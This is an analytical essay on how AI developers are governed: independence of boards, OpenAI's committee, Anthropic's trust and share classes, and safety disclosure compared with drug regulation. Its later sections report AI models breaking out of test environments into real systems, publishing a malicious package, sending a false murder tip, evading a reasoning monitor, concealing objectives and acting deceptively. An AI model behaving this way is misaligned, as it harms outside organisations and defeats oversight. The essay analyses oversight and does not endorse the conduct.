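Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied large American listed companies. They subtracted the share of insiders on each board from the share of independent directors and compared the result with several measures of long-term performance. Struggling companies tended to add independent directors, but companies whose boards were more independent did not perform better. A board could prevent accidents without improving any of these measures. Still, Hu and Oraiopoulos, who expected independence to help, also measured commercial success.

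One possible reason for the disappointing result is that chief executives influence who joins the board. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, counted directors as co-opted if they had joined after the chief executive took office. Boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results, and they paid chief executives more. Formal independence didn't remove the problem. Suppose eight of a board's ten directors are independent, but six of the eight joined after the chief executive took office. The board is 80% independent by the usual measure. Coles, Daniel and Naveen found it more informative to count only the independent directors who were there before the chief executive took office, which gives 20%.

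Personal ties to the chief executive also affect whether directors are independent. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, found that 87% of the large-company boards they studied were independent by the usual standard. The figure fell to 62% when they also considered what directors shared with the chief executive, such as a university or a home region. Boards that met both standards paid the chief executive less and were quicker to act on poor performance.

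These studies cover pay, profits and dismissals. The closest thing to a study of safety decisions may be Wowak, Ball, Post and Ketchen (2021), *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, which examined 4,271 recalls of medical products. Companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls about 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards. This is an association, and it concerns gender rather than independence. Still, a similar study of independent directors would be more useful here than any study based on exits.

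Theranos is the standard example of eminent outside directors failing to check a founder. The company claimed it could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. By 2014 its directors included George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former US secretaries of state, along with former senators and retired military officers. Two had medical backgrounds, but none specialized in laboratory testing. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, told him that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. The directors could hardly have overruled her, since her shares carried more than 99% of the votes.

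Shareholders sued Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed on claims that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for getting information about it. The parties then settled for $237.5 million. Delaware courts expect directors to set up some way to learn of safety problems when safety is central to the business. That duty applies to the directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI's commercial arm, which are both Delaware companies.

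### Seven tests for a director

A director can fail to stop an unsafe release at several points, from the appointment to the aftermath of the vote. Each point suggests a question:

1. Appointment: who chooses the director, and who can remove them?
2. Money: does the director own shares or depend on the fee?
3. Ties: has the director worked with the people under review, and could those people offer the director's next job?
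4. Expertise: would the director recognise a dangerous test result?
5. Information: can the safety staff report to the director without going through the chief executive?
6. Power: can the director, alone or with like-minded colleagues, stop a release?
7. Survival: would the decision hold if staff, investors and customers objected?

Some of these qualities are hard to combine. People with expertise in frontier models usually have ties to the companies that build them. Making a director hard to remove protects them from pressure but also makes their mistakes harder to correct.

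Ben & Jerry's illustrates the second difficulty. It kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 it announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" however much damage they did to Unilever. But a board that can do its owner great financial harm can still lose. Unilever got around the directors in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee.

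### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board did well on the tests of appointment, money and power. It was the board of a non-profit, its members chose their own successors, and no investor had a vote. Its six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI and security policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the outsiders voted on 17 November to dismiss Altman.

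The board's access to information was weaker. Toner later said that its members learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman several times gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board in that position can't easily judge a particular model, so dismissing the chief executive may look like its only strong measure.

The decision to remove Altman was reversed. The only reason the directors gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which gave staff and investors little reason to take their side. Employees had job offers from Microsoft. They also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides within three days and signed the staff's letter. When Altman returned, D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept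 a seat.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened, and published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Fortune still describes safety concerns as a reported part of the motive. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, which is a good reason to prefer their account. But they worked for the board that replaced the one under review, and OpenAI has not published the full report.

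Dismissing a popular chief executive is also much harder to sustain than delaying a product. A board that showed staff a worrying test result and asked for three more months might well have kept their support. The episode is better evidence that a board needs its employees' consent for drastic action and should have its reasons ready before it acts.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left in September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board. The SSC gained firmer powers in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Stokel-Walker reports that, under the memorandum with California, the SSC can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.

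Delaware's conditions also changed the duties of the commercial company's directors. On safety and security matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance its mission with those interests.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) doesn't normally decide whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The SSC can step in, but a release doesn't need its approval, so a hazard that nobody brings to its attention could get through.

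The overlap between the two boards is the main weakness in how OpenAI appoints its overseers. The foundation's control over the commercial company's directors should put it in charge, but at the time of the restructuring, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the commercial board. To overrule the company, most of them would have to reject decisions made by a board they sit on. The overlap does make directors more likely to know about a launch before it happens. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar, worried about the lure of profits but told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants.

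Kolter is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and clearly has the expertise. He serves only on the foundation's board, but Delaware's conditions let him, as the committee's chair, attend the commercial board's meetings and see its papers, which helps keep him informed. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells safety testing to AI developers. That gives him a professional interest in the industry, though one that depends on developers taking safety seriously.

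Delaware also required the foundation to add, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the commercial board. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, fills that role. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. He was later a trustee of Anthropic's trust and left for a job at the US government's AI safety institute. He is among the people with the most knowledge of the dangers and the closest links to the companies under review.

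Christiano's statement on joining suggests that these links have not made him deferential. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, that his joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. Having said this publicly, he would find it awkward to approve a model quietly despite bad test results, though he is only one member of the SSC.

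The SSC's decisions would probably be harder to reverse than those of OpenAI's 2023 board. The committee's power comes from an agreement with state officials, so OpenAI could not quietly abolish it after an unwelcome ruling. The committee could also delay one model without dismissing anyone, though it would still have to deal with the staff's reaction.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within what users had authorised.

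It isn't publicly clear who made the decision. Under OpenAI's normal procedure it would have been Altman or someone he designated. If so, managers gave up a planned launch on safety grounds without an order from the SSC, and the committee's power is still untested. If the SSC insisted, the case would be the best evidence so far that outside directors can stop a frontier model. Managers may also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to block it, in which case the committee's power helped even though it wasn't used.

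### How Anthropic divides ownership from control

Anthropic has no committee with a published power like the SSC's. It relies instead on five classes of common stock to control who elects the directors. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
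|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and founders | Together, 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

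The founders could get these terms because investors were so keen to buy. Ewens and Malenko found the same pattern among ordinary start-ups, where investors control fewer boards when founders have more bargaining power. Investors controlled the board after the second financing round at 60% of start-ups first funded in 2003, but at about 25% of those first funded in 2013.

Anthropic's single Class F share decides who fills the three board seats that the trust does not. The founders keep their say in how it votes even if they give away 98% of their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If a majority of them can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as Class A. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a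 time. A hostile buyer would need more than one election to take over the board, as would shareholders with a good reason to replace it.

Anthropic defends the founders' share by arguing that the founders are unusually well suited to protect its mission. They can ignore shareholders who want a faster release. But the founders also run the company, so the share protects managers from almost everyone except the trust. The main question about Anthropic's design is therefore whether the trust can restrain the founders.

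### What the trust can do

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that stockholders ordinarily elect the directors of a public benefit corporation and can replace any who give the public too much weight. The trust instead lets its trustees choose most of the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, these trustees are insulated from financial interest in the company.

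Accounts of the trust's powers differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both could be partly right, judging by the charter in force before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that this charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could presumably then ask its directors to oppose the transfer.

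It is less clear whether a decision about a dangerous release would reach those directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board. The trust does have real indirect power, because a majority of directors could demand a vote or dismiss the chief executive. But someone would have to tell them about the hazard in time, and they would have to agree. OpenAI's committee has a clearer power, because a written rule lets it halt a release, even if its members are less detached from the business.

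### How the company can overrule the trust

The trust has less control over one of its four board seats, the "designated" seat, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or tries to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

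Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq requires a company's nominating committee to be independent, but exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL points out that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's control therefore allowed an executive to help judge the trust's choices.

Of the seven board seats, the founders can fill three, the trust can fill three without anyone's approval, and the designated director holds the last. If the designated director sided with the founders in favour of a risky release, the trust could replace that director without cause only if the committee agreed or the employees supported the change. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and this seat gives them at least one way to do so.

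An employee vote has some merit because employees know the technology, and many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. In 2023 OpenAI's staff decided the dispute between their board and chief executive without any formal vote, so it may be wise to define employees' role in advance. But those employees backed the chief executive, and they had shares to sell. Anthropic's Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but many of the employees who hold them also own shares that do.

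Stockholders may have another way round the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the untried design went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter from before the listing gave the trust more protection, because converting the trust's Class T shares to ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other classes. loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October.

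So far, empty seats have weakened the trust more than any formal override. The trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026 but didn't fill the fourth seat until April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in late October, so the trust had a working majority for only a few weeks. While the board was split three to three, the charter then in force would have let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break any tie between the trust's directors and the rest.

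The trust has also been slow to replace its members. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticized it in 2024 for not having replaced two trustees, including Christiano, who had left months earlier. Careful recruitment takes time, but the trust could have prepared a list of candidates in advance.

### Who the trustees and their directors are

Trustees choose their successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic says that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The company could therefore influence the selection, but it would have much less influence than a chief executive usually has over a board. The short terms could make a dissenting trustee vulnerable to the other trustees rather than to the company.

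Four of the five positions had holders at the time of the listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national-security research institute.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology.

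None of the trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher, although AI safety is the first expertise the prospectus mentions. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. One could reply that the trustees' main task is to choose directors, which calls for judgement about people, and that they can get technical advice. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Daniela Amodei praising Stubbs for following evidence against the prevailing view in physics. That is useful in an overseer, but it would help to have at least one trustee who could question a safety test without relying on Anthropic to explain it.

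The fifth position is empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Any test of independence should take such moves seriously. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But the rule against a financial stake covers only what trustees own, and a senior job at a company worth more than $1 trillion can be worth a great deal. A two-year waiting period before a trustee could work for Anthropic would remove most of the temptation.

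The trust's directors also have more experience in business than in AI safety. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, co-founded Netflix. Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and later worked in the Trump White House. Narasimhan, a physician, runs the drug maker Novartis. Hastings was once a Microsoft director, but he and Liddell both left Microsoft more than a decade before it invested in Anthropic, so this tie probably matters less than Cuéllar's new job. Ewens and Malenko found that start-ups approaching a listing often add experienced executives like these, mainly for advice.

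Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither is an AI specialist, but Narasimhan has spent years in an industry where a bad safety result can end a product worth billions, so he may be more willing than most executives to accept losing a product for safety reasons. The directors' financial independence is harder to judge. Trustees can't have a stake in Anthropic, but that rule doesn't cover the directors they elect, and listed companies usually pay directors partly in shares.

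Coles, Daniel and Naveen classed directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. All of these directors are co-opted by that measure, because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since Anthropic's founding. The measure assumes that the chief executive influences appointments, so the label is fair if the trustees mostly accept names that the company suggests, but too harsh if they choose for themselves.

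### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No other large American developer has a publicly known equivalent of the SSC or the trust. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no separate board that could block a release Alphabet wanted. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014, then spent years negotiating for more legal independence until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

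Many directors at Alphabet and Meta are independent by stock-exchange standards, but they keep their seats only while the controlling shareholders want them. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and became part of SpaceX, which Musk controls, in February 2026.

These simpler arrangements have some advantages. Alphabet and Meta earn enough from advertising to delay a model without worrying about minimum payments to a supplier. A founder with secure control can also cancel a release quickly, without persuading investors or a divided board. But if Zuckerberg or Musk decided to release a model that their own safety staff considered dangerous, no director could block it for long.

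## Finding out what outsiders can verify

A director with the power to stop an unsafe release usually learns that something is wrong from the managers who want the release. Directors and investors can challenge those managers only if some of their information comes from elsewhere. A drug developer has to give its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, though the public sees little of it. AI developers tell the public more about their products than a private drug company does, but they choose most of the tests and write up the results themselves.

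### What a drug developer must reveal

While it is private, the heart-drug company in the earlier example has to disclose almost nothing to the public. When it raises its $30 million, it will normally file a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The notice names the directors and executives and gives the amount raised, but it doesn't cover the science. Alder, Birch and Cedar see far more, because they can refuse to invest until the founders show them the data.

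Before anyone takes the drug, the company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results with its plan for the trial, and the FDA has 30 days to object. It can also halt the trial later. If the abnormal liver readings suggested that the drug had caused serious and unexpected harm, the company would have 15 days to report them to the FDA and to the doctors running the trial, or seven days if a patient had died or come close to dying. The founders would therefore know, while the board was arguing, that the FDA was going to see the readings. That makes the cardiologist's objection harder to dismiss, even though the FDA writes to the company rather than to individual directors.

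The FDA keeps almost all of this confidential and normally won't even confirm that a company has asked to test a drug. The public relies mainly on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website where companies must register most trials after the earliest phase. They must register each trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post results within a year of collecting the main data. A company that is still seeking approval can usually postpone the results for up to two more years.

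A stock-market listing adds requirements to publish regular financial reports and announce certain events within four business days, as well as liability for misleading investors. But the company doesn't have to announce every important fact immediately. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case against Macquarie Infrastructure, that silence breaks the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something the company has said misleading. A listed drug maker may therefore be able to withhold a worrying liver result for a while if it has never commented on its liver data, but probably not if it has called the drug safe.

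Clovis Oncology shows why it helps for an agency to see the underlying data. In 2015 Clovis told investors that its lung-cancer drug shrank tumours in about 60% of patients, a figure that included responses not yet confirmed by a second scan. After the FDA asked for confirmed responses only, Clovis published a rate about half as high, and its shares lost roughly 70% of their value in a day. It later paid $20 million to settle SEC charges. Shareholders also sued the directors, several of whom had experience in drug development, for allegedly ignoring reports that showed the problem. A Delaware judge let that case proceed in 2019. If the allegation is right, the directors had the information, but Clovis corrected the figure only after the FDA stepped in.

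### How much drug companies leave out

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For decades it kept most of these letters secret, so investors had to rely on what the company announced. In 2015 FDA staff led by Peter Lurie published a study in the medical journal *BMJ* that compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' announcements.

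The letters contained 687 separate criticisms. According to RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*, the companies' press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%, including 22 of the 150 about safety. PharmaTimes' *Drugmakers omit detail on FDA drug rejections, study finds* (2015) reports that companies announced nothing for 18% of the letters, and that for another 21% the announcement matched none of the FDA's reasons. So for 24 of the 61 letters, an investor who relied on press releases would have learned none of the reasons for the rejection. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among treated patients, and only one of the seven companies mentioned this.

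The 14% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a rejection letter can include many small points about manufacturing or labelling that no press release would repeat. But in 32 of the letters, the regulator asked for a new trial to show that the drug was safe or effective. A new trial takes years and costs a great deal of money, and only 59% of those companies told the public about the request.

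Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company published its FDA rejection letter. Drug development doesn't require this secrecy. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Research News, 2015) reports that the European Medicines Agency already had to publish its reasons for rejecting a drug.

Companies disclose even less about earlier setbacks. The FDA sends a "refuse-to-file" letter when it considers an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these letters and found that companies had disclosed 16. The companies revealed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for refusal, about 5%, although most concerned scientific deficiencies rather than paperwork.

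Compliance with the rules on reporting trial results has also been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41% of 4,209 trials had posted results by the legal deadline, and 64% had posted them either on time or late. Companies did better than universities. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day, but at that time the FDA had never imposed one.

The FDA has since stopped relying on companies to describe its rejections. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) had interpreted the *BMJ* study as part of a campaign within the agency to release its rejection letters. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 about drugs it had not approved, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. This is the agency's own policy, so a future commissioner could reverse it.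 It also covers only drugs that get as far as an application, and most fail earlier. The heart-drug company's liver readings would still be confidential.

### What AI developers must reveal

The main public document about an AI model's safety is its system card, which the developer publishes at release to describe the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Developers began publishing system cards voluntarily and could skip them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

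California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made something like a system card compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law makes it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own framework, as Anthropic had argued such a law should. Anthropic supported the bill and said it would formalise what several developers already did.

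SB 53 also requires a large developer to provide an anonymous channel through which the staff who assess and manage its most serious risks can report dangers, and to share the reports with its directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses a particular executive or director, the company need not share it with that person. This is the closest American law comes to giving an AI company's directors safety information that the chief executive hasn't filtered, though the company itself runs the channel. The rule doesn't cover the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because they aren't directors.

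The law requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. A developer must tell California's emergency-services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The term mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A drug company, by comparison, has to report a serious and unexpected reaction in even one patient.

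California doesn't require anyone to check a developer's report before the model goes on sale. The attorney general can sue afterwards for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The published frameworks do give outsiders a standard to apply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation only because the framework and the model's report were both public, but it had no way to inspect the safeguards.

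New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Both state laws may change, because a December 2025 presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that follow that chapter send a report on each model's risks to the EU's AI Office, normally before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, fine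 the developer and order it to withdraw the model. But the AI Office keeps most of what it receives confidential, so a director or small investor learns little from it.

The table sets out the main rules in both fields.

| Rule | What the company must reveal | Who receives or checks it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA trial rules | Trial plans and data; serious unexpected harm within 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening | The FDA, in confidence | The FDA can halt the trial or refuse approval |
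| ClinicalTrials.gov | Most trials after the earliest phase, and their results | The public; government staff check the quality of entries | Fines, originally up to $10,000 a day |
| California's SB 53 | Risk framework; report with each frontier model; critical incidents within 15 days | The public sees the framework and reports; the state receives incident reports in confidence | Up to $1 million per violation |
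| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar documents; incidents within 72 hours | The state's financial regulator and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk report on each of the most capable models; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office, mostly in confidence | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
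| US securities law, after a listing | Facts that matter to investors | SEC staff review filings but don't vouch for them; investors can sue | Fines and damages |

Only the FDA can keep a product off the market until it is satisfied with the evidence. Under the other rules, a company can release a product first and be held accountable for it afterward.

### What Anthropic's listing adds

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic sent the SEC a draft prospectus confidentially, as American companies are allowed to do. The public first saw the document on 26 October, 24 days before trading began.

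The prospectus is candid in places. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure the models' alignment "may decline" as a result. Claude also does a growing share of the company's safety research, and Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could undermine that work. This should trouble directors, because the board's information about safety may increasingly depend on the models it is supposed to oversee.

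Commentators disagree about how frank the document is. Nolan described its risk disclosures as perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz thought it understated both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both judgements can be right, because a warning about human extinction is extraordinary in a prospectus but too general to help anyone judge whether a particular model was safe to release.

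SEC staff ask questions about a draft prospectus and can hold it up until they are satisfied with the answers, but they don't audit safety tests. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states, as every American prospectus must, that the commission has not judged its accuracy or adequacy. Private lawsuits do more to discourage false statements. If a prospectus is materially misleading, people who bought the shares can sue the company and each of its directors, and a director's main defence is to show that they investigated reasonably. Anthropic's outside directors therefore had a personal reason to question what management wrote about safety, which they hadn't had while the company was private.

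Securities law requires companies to disclose only facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. An accident that caused $1 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe under California law, but that is less than 0.1% of the $1.5 trillion at which Lichtenberg valued Anthropic. Investors might still care because the accident could affect future sales or lead to lawsuits. If a smaller failure harmed only people outside the company, the company might not have to disclose it. The SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so it probably wouldn't apply if Claude broke into someone else's computers.

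Securities law also doesn't require companies to disclose which test results would stop a release, whether safety staff objected to a release, or who overruled them. Ellen Aprill, the tax-law scholar quoted earlier, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well companies are governed because they are "not required to make very much public".

A listing may also make it harder for Amazon or Google to learn about a hazard privately. A listed company generally can't share important undisclosed facts with selected shareholders unless they agree to keep them confidential. If Anthropic showed Amazon an alarming test result, Amazon would have to keep it confidential and would probably have to stop trading Anthropic's shares for a time. An investor that wants to remain free to sell might therefore prefer not to be told about such results.

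Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the risk section, about 30% of the filing, covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Delaware requires this report only every two years and doesn't require an independent check. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. He proposes a "Public Risk Statement" that would include who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. These would be good questions to ask about release decisions too, but the company would also write this statement, so it would have the same weakness as the existing report unless someone else could test its claims.

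### What outsiders learned from Anthropic's incidents

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models had acted on real computer systems without permission. Nearly all the information came from the company, and some of it came months late.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real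 systems within about an hour.

Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking: it had found all three incidents by 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic hadn't yet managed to reach the third. Without Anthropic's search, outsiders might never have connected these events with an AI model. Anthropic searched because a competitor had made an embarrassing disclosure, not because a director or regulator had asked.

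Six weeks later the company made two corrections to its account. One was to add a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an outside organisation that was preparing to investigate. Preparing for an outside review therefore led the company to find another incident before the review began.

The other correction was to Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July Anthropic had called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. Further tests suggested that the models had played down evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A director who relied on the July report would have underestimated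 the danger for six weeks, even though Anthropic had published what it believed at the time. Anthropic also released the transcript of the most serious case, which let other researchers check its interpretation.

Managers can lack information too, and a rule that forces them to reveal what they know can't uncover problems they don't know about. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake. The company's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe either.

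The false police tip shows the same problem. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police had not known about it until then. They found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

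The authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)). If Novaknown's date is right, 81 days passed between the tip and the report. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72, and the company then took nine days to tell the police. A reporting deadline like California's, which runs from the day of discovery, would not have shortened the 72 days. Anthropic had published the results of a search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins and similar incidents 19 days before it found the tip.

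Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described four kinds of misbehaviour, some of it on government websites, but named none of the organisations affected. The public learned from the police which force was involved. Anthropic said it had left out names and some details at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means readers can't check Anthropic's judgement that the effects were minimal unless an affected organisation speaks up.

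None of these incidents clearly meets California's definition of a critical safety incident, so Anthropic could probably have withheld them without breaking SB 53. The EU's broader definition might cover some of the break-ins, but reports to the AI Office aren't normally public. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the incidents while it was preparing to sell shares. It may also have worried about being sued later for leaving them out of its prospectus. Worry about such lawsuits can't fully explain this kind of openness, because OpenAI, which wasn't listed, disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September.

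### Which differences weaken the comparison with biotech

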